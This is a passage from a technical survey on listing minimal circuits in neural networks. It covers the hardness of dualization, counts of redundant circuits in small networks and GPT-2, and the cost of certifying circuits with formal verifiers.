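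For 50 parallel pathways, a program might find all 50 circuits within a few thousand checks, but proving that there is no 51st takes more than 10¹⁵ checks. The third premise of the case for output-sensitive methods, that the list of circuits is short, is therefore too weak for methods that rely only on the check, because they also need the list of blocking sets to be short. That second list is useful to someone who wants to disable a behaviour, since it contains every minimal way to do so.

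The bound does not apply to methods that use the network's structure. For example, the program described earlier for the clique networks lists their circuits by choosing edges and makes no checks. Among methods that rely on the check, the solver loop is close to optimal, using at most m + 1 times the minimum number of checks.

### Dualization

Between checks, the loop must find the next seed, a set of components that contains no listed circuit and hits every listed blocking set. Deciding whether one exists amounts to duality testing, which means testing whether each list is exactly the other's collection of minimal hitting sets. The related problem of dualization is to list all the minimal hitting sets of a given collection of sets. A polynomial-time algorithm for duality testing would give an output-polynomial one for dualization, and vice versa.

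In 1996 Fredman and Khachiyan found two algorithms for duality testing that run in quasi-polynomial time, in which the exponent grows slowly with the size of the input. Elbassioni says the faster one takes N^O(log N / log log N) time, where N is the total size of both lists. Ignoring constants, the exponent is about 4.6 when N is a million and 7.5 when N is a trillion. In 1999 Gurvich and Khachiyan showed how to use such a test to list the circuits and blocking sets of any monotone check together, in time quasi-polynomial in the combined length of the lists.

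Nobody knows whether polynomial time is possible. *Computational Aspects of Monotone Dualization* (Eiter, Makino and Gottlob, 2006) described the question as already open for more than 25 years. In October 2026, *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) seemed to answer it by proving that dualization has no output-polynomial algorithm if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra discovered the proof, and the three researchers reconstructed and checked it.

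The paper is dated October 12, two weeks before the hypothesis was reported refuted. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced independent refutations on October 26. The conclusion about dualization therefore no longer follows, and the question is open again. The refutations make little practical difference to SAT solvers, since Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables.

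The paper's reduction does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still shows how hard the problem could be. It divides the variables of a 3-SAT formula into k blocks and creates one element for each assignment of truth values to a block's variables. There is one set to hit for each block, containing all of that block's elements, and one for each clause, containing the elements that satisfy it. Each satisfying assignment then gives a minimal hitting set with exactly one element from each block.

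Other minimal hitting sets may take two elements from the same block, and there could be too many of these to list. The proof therefore replaces each set with many padded versions, using polynomials of degree below t to label the elements, so that any two elements from one block together hit every version of nearly every set. Two different polynomials agree at no more than t − 1 points, so the pair leaves at most t − 1 sets for other elements to hit. Two elements are enough for each of these, so a minimal hitting set that contains such a pair has at most 2 + 2(t − 1) = 2t elements. The proof chooses t so that 2t is less than k. Brute force can then list all the small minimal hitting sets, and the formula has a solution exactly when this list leaves out a minimal hitting set.

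For a formula with n variables, the resulting lists have size roughly 2^(n^(2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. An output-polynomial dualization algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT in roughly that time. A much slower 3-SAT algorithm could still refute the exponential-time hypothesis, since it would only need to beat 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0. Even if the hypothesis is false, dualization has no output-polynomial algorithm under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT cannot be solved in about 2^(n^(2/3)) steps.

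Proving that duality testing is hard, assuming only P ≠ NP, would be difficult. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that if the problem were coNP-hard in the usual sense, the Fredman–Khachiyan algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time. Elbassioni's lower bounds need no assumption, but they cover only particular methods, including the two Fredman–Khachiyan algorithms. On the alternating series-and-parallel formulas, the slower of the two makes a superpolynomial number of recursive calls in N, as does a wider class of procedures that branch on one variable at a time. For the faster one, Elbassioni proves a superpolynomial bound on other lists, which use the padding from the October reduction. On these same lists, Berge multiplication, which takes in the sets to be hit one at a time, must build an intermediate list of superpolynomial length. Implementations of the two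 Fredman–Khachiyan algorithms have generally run much faster than their worst-case guarantees.

Dualization is easier when all the sets to be hit are small. In *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs*, Mary (2026) notes that known algorithms list the minimal hitting sets in incremental polynomial time when every set has at most a fixed number r of elements. Mary also proves that polynomial delay is impossible for r ≥ 4 if the strong exponential-time hypothesis holds. That hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so it is false if the ordinary one is.

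Listing circuits is therefore feasible when the check is monotone and the minimal blocking sets are small. If every minimal blocking set has at most three components, a program can find them all by testing every set of up to three components, then list the circuits as the minimal hitting sets of those blocking sets. The 50 steps in series meet this condition even though they have 2⁵⁰ circuits, but the 50 parallel pathways do not, because each of their minimal blocking sets has 50 components.

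### Searching for blocking sets by size

Hadad and colleagues use small blocking sets to look for a smallest circuit. Their algorithm first removes each component on its own and records those whose removal makes the network fail. Then it computes a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far and checks whether that set is a sufficient circuit. If so, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, the algorithm moves on to pairs, then to sets of three, and so on up to a chosen limit, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set.

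Each stage gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set found so far, so it cannot have fewer components than a minimum hitting set for those sets. If that hitting set passes the check, its size equals the bound, so it is a smallest circuit. A greedy circuit whose size equals the bound is also a smallest circuit, even if the hitting set fails the check.

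On the 10-neuron network, the first stage checks each of the eight hidden neurons and finds the blocking sets {A}, {B} and {C}. Their minimum hitting set is {A, B, C}, so any circuit needs at least three hidden neurons. This set fails its own check because it has no edge neurons. The second stage checks the ten pairs among the other five hidden neurons and finds that nine are blocking sets. The minimum hitting set is now the triangle's circuit, which passes. The algorithm uses 20 checks in total, including one for each of the two hitting sets, to prove that no circuit is smaller.

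With 100 components and blocking sets of up to three, the number of sets to check is at most

100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,750.

Raising the limit to four would add another 3,921,225 sets. For n components and a limit of t, the number of sets grows roughly as nᵗ/t!. Because t is in the exponent of n, the algorithm is not fixed-parameter tractable in t. The sets within a stage are independent, so a program can check them in parallel, but this only divides the checks among the processors.

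The algorithm does not have polynomial delay either. It looks for a single circuit instead of a list, and it can take exponential time to find it. With 20 parallel pathways, no blocking set has fewer than 20 components. Without a size limit, the algorithm makes about 481 billion checks before it finds the first blocking set, and its lower bound stays at zero until then. A greedy pass finds one of the smallest circuits in 40 checks. On 50 steps in series, by contrast, the algorithm needs 5,052 checks to find a smallest circuit and prove that no smaller one exists.

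Finding the minimum hitting set is also NP-hard, but Hadad and colleagues use solvers that often handle it well in practice. If every blocking set has at most three components, the running time is also guaranteed to be manageable for small circuits. A program can branch as in the earlier vertex-cover example, picking a blocking set it has not yet hit and trying each of its components. Finding a circuit of k components this way takes at most about 3ᵏ attempts, so the search is FPT in k.

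The solver loop can avoid going through blocking sets in order of size if the solver always returns a smallest possible seed. The first seed to pass the check is then a smallest circuit. Each seed that fails yields a minimal blocking set, however large, which adds a condition that rules out that seed. For the 20 parallel pathways, at most 801 seeds with up to two components can fail, and each takes at most 41 checks, so the total is below 33,000 checks instead of 481 billion. In general, the number of failed seeds can still grow as nᵏ for a smallest circuit of k components.

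### Circuit sizes with blocking sets of up to three

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithm with a limit of three neurons per set on a handwritten-digit network, using 50 images, five of each digit. They required each circuit's score for the correct digit to stay within 2.0 of the full network's while both the image and the replacement activations varied over small regions. They ran the checks on 14 parallel workers. The network has 31 neurons outside its input layer, although the description of this experiment gives 34. With 31 neurons there are at most 4,991 sets of up to three, and with 34 there are at most 6,579.

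The greedy circuits were never smaller than the lower bound, and in some runs they matched it. In some runs, the hitting set itself passed the check. The hitting-set algorithm was slower than both greedy removal and binary search. For one image, the empty circuit passed the check, and the researchers left this case out of their results.

These results suggest that blocking sets of up to three neurons can be enough to find a smallest circuit in a small network. However, the verifier had a limit of 30 seconds per check, and a set whose check timed out must not count as a blocking set, because a false blocking set could make the lower bound too high.

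The other condition is that the check must be monotone. The theorem that would guarantee this does not apply to this network's fully connected layers, as explained earlier, so the lower bound may not be valid. Agreement between the two methods does not show that the bound is valid. In the XOR network, a greedy pass stops at five components and the hitting-set algorithm also gives a lower bound of five, but the smallest circuit has only one component.

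## How many circuits a trained network contains

The third of the four premises is that the list of circuits is short. Whether this is true depends on what training produces, so theorems alone cannot settle it. Researchers have counted every circuit only in very small networks. In language models, they have repeatedly searched for circuits that perform the same task and compared the results, which is weaker evidence about the length of the list.

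### Complete counts in small networks

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small multilayer perceptrons on logic functions and tested every possible circuit. One of their networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contains 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that give the right answer on all four inputs. If every subset of the network's 18 connections counts as a candidate circuit, about one in 3,000 is perfect.

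They also counted interpretations, which explain a circuit by labelling its neurons as logic gates. The 85 circuits have 45,543 interpretations, an average of 536 each. One neuron can have several valid labels. For example, a neuron that is on only when both its inputs are 1 computes AND if "on" means true, but NAND if "on" means false.

For a program, 85 circuits is a short list, though these numbers would discourage a person looking for the one true explanation. The list of subset-minimal circuits can't be longer, and it is probably shorter, because the 85 include circuits that contain smaller perfect ones. In the six-component XOR network from earlier, only five of the 16 sufficient circuits were subset-minimal. Comparing the 3,570 pairs among the 85 would show which are subset-minimal. The complete enumeration would also reveal the minimal blocking sets, whose number limits any method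 that relies only on the check.

Méloux and colleagues also examined the last part of a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each still works when the rest of the network is kept whole, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. The number that are subset-minimal could be much smaller, because a single minimal circuit with 12 spare components, which can be added in any combination without doing harm, gives 4,096 sufficient circuits.

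The evidence on growth casts more doubt on the premise. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, or about 29-fold per added neuron in each layer. This count covers only circuits with a sparsity above 0.3, which excludes those that keep most of the network. At 536 interpretations per circuit, 910,000 would correspond to about 1,700 circuits, but the true number could be lower because larger circuits have more neurons to label. The median therefore shows that interpretations multiply quickly with width, but not how quickly the number of subset-minimal circuits grows.

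*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* counts equivalent circuits in similar networks and also finds significantly more of them in wider layers. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlate only weakly with uniqueness. Task difficulty is a strong predictor of uniqueness, since networks trained on simpler tasks have more redundant circuits.

This agrees with another result from Méloux and colleagues, who trained networks on up to four tasks at once. The count fell as they added tasks, plausibly because a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity for duplicates. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, which should reduce the count for each one, but they are also thousands of neurons wide, which should increase it. Experiments on networks this small can't show which effect is stronger.

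### Searching GPT-2 again and again

Nobody can test every circuit in GPT-2, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that do the same task but share as few edges as possible. Their main task is indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A circuit is correct on this prompt if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

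They used DiscoGP, a program that gives every edge an adjustable score and converts the score into a probability of keeping that edge. Training changes the scores to reduce a total loss:

loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ꜀ · completeness + λₒ · overlap

The fidelity term is high when the circuit does the task badly, and the sparsity term is high when it keeps many edges. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. Chen, Jin and colleagues added the overlap term, which adds up the probabilities of keeping each edge in an earlier circuit and divides the total by the number of edges in the model. The λ values set the weight of each penalty. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in this graph, so reusing an entire earlier circuit of 1,158 edges would add 0.036 to the overlap term, and reusing 96 of them would add 0.003.

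With this penalty, they found two circuits that were correct on every prompt. Circuit A has 1,158 edges and circuit B has 1,289, and the two circuits share only 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is roughly twice what chance would produce, although the paper describes it as close to chance.

The two circuits are not independent backups. Removing A from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. The remaining model still contained 1,193 of B's edges, so either B needs some of the 96 shared edges or other parts of the model interfere with it. The completeness term encourages this result. If adding edges could never break a circuit, two complete circuits would have to share edges, because otherwise removing one would leave the other intact and the task would survive.

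The researchers then ran the search 20 times and tried other methods. The table shows their results for the same task. Edge Pruning is Bhaskar and colleagues' method, and the researchers ran ACDC with both patching and zero-ablation.

| Method | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, random restarts | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
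| DiscoGP, overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.59% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the task | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on all output probabilities | 499 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |
| ACDC, patched | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

The ACDC runs differed only in the arbitrary order in which the program considered the attention heads within each layer. With patching, about half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run.

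Restarting DiscoGP from random scores gave almost as much variety as the penalty did, so the penalty did not create the variety. But the penalised circuits overlap much more than random sets of edges would. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would together cover about 14,300 edges, and almost certainly no edge would appear in all 20. The 20 penalised circuits together cover half as many edges, and 11 edges appear in all of them.

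### Three edges that do most of the work

Those 11 shared edges give the right answer on more than 90% of prompts with all other edges zero-ablated. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched the subsets of this core and found a circuit of only three edges that reaches 86.7%. It is a single chain from the input through the first multilayer perceptron and an attention head in layer 10 to the output.

The paper tested whether any of the three edges was indispensable by removing them from the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to between 31% and 32%. The rest of the model kept running in this experiment, although the paper states that performance barely changes when one edge is removed "within the three-edge sheaf" (a sheaf is its term for a circuit that works alone). When the chain runs alone, cutting any link stops the input from reaching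 the output, so the circuit needs all three edges even though the full model can do without any one of them.

All 20 circuits contain the chain, because it lies within their shared core. If the faithfulness check required 80% accuracy, the chain would be a subset-minimal circuit inside each of them. The 20 large circuits might then correspond to only one entry on the list, even though they look very different.

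Other entries exist, since the researchers still found good circuits when they excluded any one of the three edges. When they excluded all three, DiscoGP found no circuit above 80% for the whole task, but it did find accurate circuits when it treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

With a threshold of 99%, the chain would fail, and the 20 circuits might contain 20 different minimal ones. Pruning each circuit until no proper part of it passed would help settle whether they do, but the earlier hardness result means this could be infeasible for an ordinary check.

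Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for one answer. Thirty edges have about a billion subsets. If we divide the range of possible totals into a million narrow bands, the average band contains over a thousand subsets. Subsets in the same band are interchangeable for any check that tolerates such small differences. Their proof refines this argument to show that circuits with little overlap exist. The proof assumes that the edges' contributions approximately add up, but removing an edge from a real model can also change what later components do.

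### Why repeated search is only sampling

The solver loop in the previous section also searches repeatedly, but it rules out every circuit it has already found and can prove that the list is complete. The overlap penalty only discourages reuse, so a later run could return a circuit that an earlier run found. A failed run also doesn't prove that no circuits remain, because the optimiser may have missed one.

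The penalty also makes the sample unrepresentative. A complete list would have separate entries for two circuits that differ in one edge, but the penalty steers the search away from circuits this similar. The results can therefore show how different two circuits may be, but not how many circuits there are.

Even with unbiased sampling, 20 runs would reveal little about the list's length. If the list had 70 entries and each run chose one uniformly at random, all 20 results would differ about 5% of the time. Twenty different results would therefore be fairly good evidence that the list has more than 70 entries, but could not distinguish a thousand entries from a trillion.

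### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this in five models from Pythia, a public family of language models. The task is to copy from earlier in the prompt, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce D. Four conditions each use words from a different frequency band, and a fifth uses a natural mixture. ACDC extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in total.

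In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions from the same condition. Yet circuits from all five models worked about equally well on the data from another extraction, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

The researchers then took the edges shared by all five conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for only one condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so they were hardly specialised. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The edges shared by all five recovered only 14% in the largest model, which suggests that the computation can take several interchangeable routes.

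To check that the tests behind this finding could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first word. In six models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

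The two papers, which share a co-author, Jingcheng Niu, can be reconciled. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows that accurate circuits can have few edges in common, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that low overlap does not establish that circuits work differently. Nobody has applied the second paper's transfer and activation-swapping tests to circuits A and B. The second paper also leaves open whether the model has several independent pathways or ACDC makes unstable choices among edges that hardly matter. According to the paper, ablating several circuits together would help to distinguish these possibilities.

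Researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of "the same mechanism". In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study the related problem of determining whether two models share an interpretation, and note that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

A listing algorithm works with edges, so it has to print a thousand circuits even if they all share one mechanism. A reader, however, might need only one explanation of the mechanism and a description of how the circuits vary.

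### Three ways to deal with many circuits

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, any circuit is acceptable if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people change it. This is reasonable for prediction, but someone who knew only the three-edge chain in GPT-2 might expect that cutting one edge would stop the model from performing the task, when the cut would barely affect the full model.

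Another response is to impose stricter criteria until fewer circuits qualify. The Edge Pruning results partly support this. When circuits had to match all the model's output probabilities instead of just doing the task, the edges common to every circuit rose from 11% of an average circuit to 45%. The circuits also became about 50% larger. A stricter check may make the results more consistent but the explanations longer.

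Stricter criteria may still leave ties between circuits. In 2026 an experiment posted on an online forum enumerated every subcircuit of a tiny network trained on XOR. Several sets of neurons gave perfect answers, and neither noisy inputs nor inputs outside the normal range distinguished the two best. One did slightly better when the neurons' activations were changed. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the series, adds counterfactual tests, which may identify the best set of neurons. But the leading ways of connecting those neurons all received the same score, so the tests did not determine which edges to choose.

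A third possibility is to accept that there are many circuits and describe them together. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, do this with three kinds of gate, defined by how a component depends on the components that feed it:

- **AND:** it has its effect only if all of them are present.
- **OR:** it has its full effect if at least one is present.
- **ADDER:** each one contributes part of the effect.

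A minimal faithful circuit keeps every edge into an AND or ADDER gate, but only one edge into each OR gate. A model with ten independent OR gates, each with three incoming edges, therefore has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such circuits. A list of the ten gates and their 30 incoming edges is enough to describe all of these choices.

Ordinary searches tend to miss OR gates, as they do backup components, because they disturb one edge of a working model at a time. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of such tests, which systematically miss causes that act simultaneously.

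Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore add a reverse search, which starts from a run on an altered prompt and restores one edge at a time. Restoring either edge of an OR gate turns the gate on, while restoring only one edge of an AND gate has no effect. Edges that matter only in the original search belong to AND gates, edges that matter only in the reverse search belong to OR gates, and edges that matter in both belong to ADDER gates.

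In tests on GPT-2 Small, removing one edge of an OR gate usually had little effect, as expected from the definition. The edges into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while those into an AND gate typically came from components with different functions. Searching in both directions also made results more stable. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 90 for Edge Pruning and about 22 for ACDC.

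The method avoids testing combinations of edges because it assumes that every gate is one of these three kinds. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds, such as XOR gates, may exist. The labels also depend on the two searches keeping similar numbers of edges. If the numbers differ too much, some ADDER edges look like AND or OR edges.

The full model tolerates the loss of any one edge in the three-edge chain, but not of any two. A formula made of ANDs and ORs can express "at least two of these three" only by repeating some edges, but the method assigns each edge to a single gate. Its description of the circuits would therefore have to leave out or distort this rule.

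## Running times reported for circuit and explanation extraction

Even a short list of circuits takes a long time to produce if each faithfulness check is slow. In published experiments, one check takes anywhere from less than a millisecond to more than a minute. Most of the difference comes from whether the check covers a few sampled inputs or a whole region of inputs.

### What a verifier has to prove

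Hadad and colleagues certify a circuit by stacking it with the full network, so that a verifier can bound the difference between the two outputs over a whole region. They set the outputs of components outside the circuit to zero.

Stacking helps because the two outputs usually rise and fall together. Suppose the network's score ranges from 3 to 7 over the region and the circuit's score is always 0.5 lower, so it ranges from 2.5 to 6.5. These ranges alone would allow a difference as large as 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, but a verifier that tracks how both scores depend on the shared input can prove that the difference is only 0.5.

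The slow part is handling the ReLU neurons that can be on or off within the region. For each one, the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases and compute new bounds for both, so each of these neurons can double the number of cases. This method is called branch and bound.

The handwritten-digit network has 24 hidden neurons, but the stacked model can have 48, which allows 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, combinations. The traffic-sign network has 24,704 hidden activations because each of its 48 filters produces a grid of values. Bounds usually settle most neurons without splitting, so typical running times are far below the worst case. But because verification is coNP-hard, some slow cases are probably unavoidable.

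### Times for four small image networks

Hadad and colleagues compared greedy passes that used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, with greedy passes that checked only sampled inputs. Each certified circuit had to stay within tolerance near three given images. The networks classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs, or help steer an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet). The table gives the average time per circuit and, in the last column, the share of circuits from the sampled search that a verifier later confirmed over the whole input region.

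| Network | Components | Sampled inputs | Certified input region | Certified patching region | Sampled circuits confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 5,409 s | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 991 s | 2,907 s | 27.6% |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 612 s | 715 s | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 180 s | 176 s | 9.5% |

All the circuits the certified searches found were robust. A greedy pass checks each component once, and certifying an input region took about 20 seconds per component on MNIST and 41 seconds on CIFAR-10.

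In the table, certification was between 2,000 and 18,000 times slower than sampling. The MNIST ratio is probably too low. The sampled search does the same work whatever the size of the region, and it took about 0.015 seconds in runs for two other region sizes. A few slow runs probably raised the average to 0.31 seconds. With a sampling time of 0.015 seconds, the certified search would be about 40,000 times slower.

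These networks are much smaller than GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters. The MNIST network has 10,479, and the traffic-sign network, the largest of the four, has about 273,000. The experiments ran on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, except for those on TaxiNet, which ran on a CPU.

The regions are also small. In the main MNIST experiment, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, the average time rose to 1,700 seconds and the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A circuit that contains 93% of the network explains very little, so a faster verifier alone would not make certificates over large regions useful.

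Time limits also weaken the results. The researchers stopped any query that reached 45 seconds of branch and bound and recorded the answer as unknown. To keep the circuit provably faithful, a program has to keep any component whose query returns unknown, even if removing it would have been harmless. The finished circuit may therefore contain components that nobody has shown to be necessary, and a greedy pass that hits the time limit may not reach the level of minimality that its theorem guarantees.

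### Certifying the replacement values

In the table's patching column, the image stays fixed and only the replacement values vary, over the activations that nearby images would produce. The stacked model therefore has two separate inputs, and the full network passes its activations to the circuit's missing components. Hadad and colleagues stack three networks to certify both regions at once.

Circuits found with zero-ablation or mean-ablation often failed this test. Between 33% and 63% passed, depending on the network and the ablation. The CIFAR-10 figures are uncertain because 31% of the checks timed out at the 120-second limit, and the researchers excluded them. They report that 46.4% of the zero-ablation circuits passed, but the true share could be between 32% and 63%.

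On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. On MNIST, they were smaller than the zero-ablation circuits, with an average of 17.0 neurons instead of 20.0. But a circuit can leave out important neurons when the patching region is small, because those neurons keep almost their original values. The average fell to 11.3 neurons with a region half as wide and rose to 23.2 with one five times as wide. If the region contained only the original image, even an empty circuit would pass. A narrow region therefore mainly identifies the components that respond to small changes in the image.

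Widening the patching region can reduce the running time. On TaxiNet, widening it from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the time from 176 seconds to 89, likely because more removals failed and a verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

### The cost of a list

Suppose every circuit on a list costs as much as one of these greedy passes.

| Certificate | 100 circuits | 3,000 circuits |
|---|---|---|
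| MNIST, input region | 17 hours | 21 days |
| Traffic signs, input region | 28 hours | 34 days |
| CIFAR-10, input region | 3.4 days | 103 days |
| CIFAR-10, patching region | 6.3 days | 188 days |

A list of 3,000 circuits is plausible, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last part of an MNIST network, although some of these may not be subset-minimal. A complete search with the solver loop would also have to find the minimal blocking sets, each of which takes about as long to find as a circuit.

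In their hitting-set experiment, Hadad and colleagues found that running checks in parallel on 14 workers was nearly 14 times as fast as running them on one. If every check ran to its time limit, a single image could still take three hours on 14 workers, or 42 hours on one.

Exhaustive search is feasible for TaxiNet, the smallest network. Its eight filters allow only 256 circuits, and at 22.5 seconds per check, a program could test all of them in 96 minutes. Exhaustive search would take about 1,300 years for the MNIST network, which has 31 neurons.

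With sampled checks, 3,000 greedy passes on the CIFAR-10 network would take less than 12 minutes, so the fourth premise is reasonable for checks on known inputs. For certified checks, it holds only in the smallest networks or when the list is very short.

### Certified explanations of inputs

Verifiers can also certify explanations in terms of input features. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, describe VeriX+, a program that looks for a subset-minimal sufficient reason made up of pixels or words, while the others vary only within a small range. Its predecessor, VeriX, checked the features one at a time. VeriX+ makes three improvements:

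- **Order:** it calculates how far each feature alone could lower the score of the predicted class, and tries to discard the least influential features first.
- **Groups:** it tests half of the features together, and divides a group further only if the test fails.
- **Rival classes:** it first checks whether the decision could change to the most likely alternative, because a single successful rival ends the check.

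Together these changes cut the average time from 439 seconds to 42 for a convolutional network on MNIST, from 1,898 to 251 on traffic signs, and from 1,617 to 371 on CIFAR-10. The better order also reduced the average explanation size on traffic signs from 569 pixels to 356. The experiments ran on a workstation with 16 CPUs and 32 gigabytes of memory.

Wu and colleagues also tested two transformers, one that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway and one that judges whether a film review is positive. The average time fell from 749 seconds to 378 for the first and from 161 seconds to 37 for the second. They left out reviews whose explanations had 50 or more words or word fragments, so the second average may be too low for reviews in general.

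A variant of the program uses QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints. It needs about log₂ n checks if none of an image's n pixels matter, and 2(n − 1) if they all do. For the MNIST convolutional network, it made 211 checks on average to find an explanation of 82 pixels out of 784. On CIFAR-10, it made 985 checks to find an explanation of 489 pixels out of 1,024. Across six image networks, it made between 2.0 and 2.6 checks for every pixel in the explanation, so the number of checks depended much more on the size of the explanation than on the size of the image.

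If circuit searches had the same ratio, group tests would save little in the networks Hadad and colleagues studied. The certified MNIST circuits contain about half of the neurons, so a group search would need about 32 checks instead of 31. On CIFAR-10, where the circuits for an input region average 19 of 72 filters, it would need about 39. Group tests could save much more in a language model whose circuits contain a tiny fraction of its connections, if the check is monotone.

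The individual checks were also much faster than those for circuits. With QuickXplain, each took about 0.16 seconds on the MNIST convolutional network and 0.49 seconds on the CIFAR-10 one. VeriX+ analyses one network instead of a stacked pair and only has to show that the decision stays the same, whereas Hadad and colleagues limit the change in a numerical score. The networks and regions also differ, so these timings don't isolate the effect of each factor. Wu and colleagues say their method still does not scale to large language models, which they attribute to the complexity of the problem.

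Because neural additive models are simpler, the algorithm by Bassan and colleagues described earlier is guaranteed to find a smallest explanation for them, not just a subset-minimal one. The table compares the algorithm with a greedy pass that considers features in order of sensitivity.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Time | Greedy explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features | 36 s | 16.3 features | 637 s |
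| CREDIT | 3.8 features | 133 s | 3.8 features | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features | 318 s | 9.5 features | 250 s |

Obtaining the stronger guarantee took less time on two datasets and more on the third. On CREDIT, the greedy pass found explanations almost as small, but it could not prove that they were close to the minimum size.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 seconds on CREDIT and 7 on FICO HELOC, but a verifier could confirm only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations. Sampling can miss a narrow peak or dip in a feature's function, even when that function has a single input.

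### Certificates about the choice of examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) avoids verifiers by offering a different guarantee, that a circuit is stable when someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if there is strong statistical evidence that the search would select it in more than a fraction τ of such samples.

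The guarantee covers up to r changes to the examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For image networks, the researchers usually set p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. This gives r = 1 because each image remains in only 40% of the samples, so changing one image can alter the search's result in at most 40% of them. A component selected in 95% of the samples would still be selected in at least 55%, a majority.

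The paper's theorem states that the method would make the same decision about the component after the change, but the proof supports only the weaker majority claim. If the share fell from 95% to 55%, it would still be a majority, but the evidence would be too weak for the method to keep the component, and the new circuit would leave it out.

The largest guarantees reported for GPT-2 Small, with r = 59, use 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99. A sample therefore contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of samples are empty, so the results depend on what the program does with an empty sample.

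The method takes very little compute. For one image class on ResNet-101, a large image network, an ordinary search took 1.0 second and the full certificate took 2.4 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Running the search 1,000 times from scratch would have taken about 17 minutes. Anani and colleagues avoid this by scoring each image once and reusing the scores in every sample. This works only if the search combines separate scores for each example. It would not work for ACDC, because each removal depends on the earlier ones, so 1,000 samples would require 1,000 complete runs.

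The certificate does not cover faithfulness or minimality, and the paper's accuracy figures are weak evidence of faithfulness. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes, but on ImageNet photographs the certified circuits were right 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%. Each circuit was also tested only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

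### Approximate searches in language models

For language models, researchers reduce computation by sampling prompts and estimating the effect of most removals instead of testing them. The useful measure of running time is the number of passes through the model. A forward pass runs the model once. A backward pass calculates how strongly the output responds to each activation, and takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

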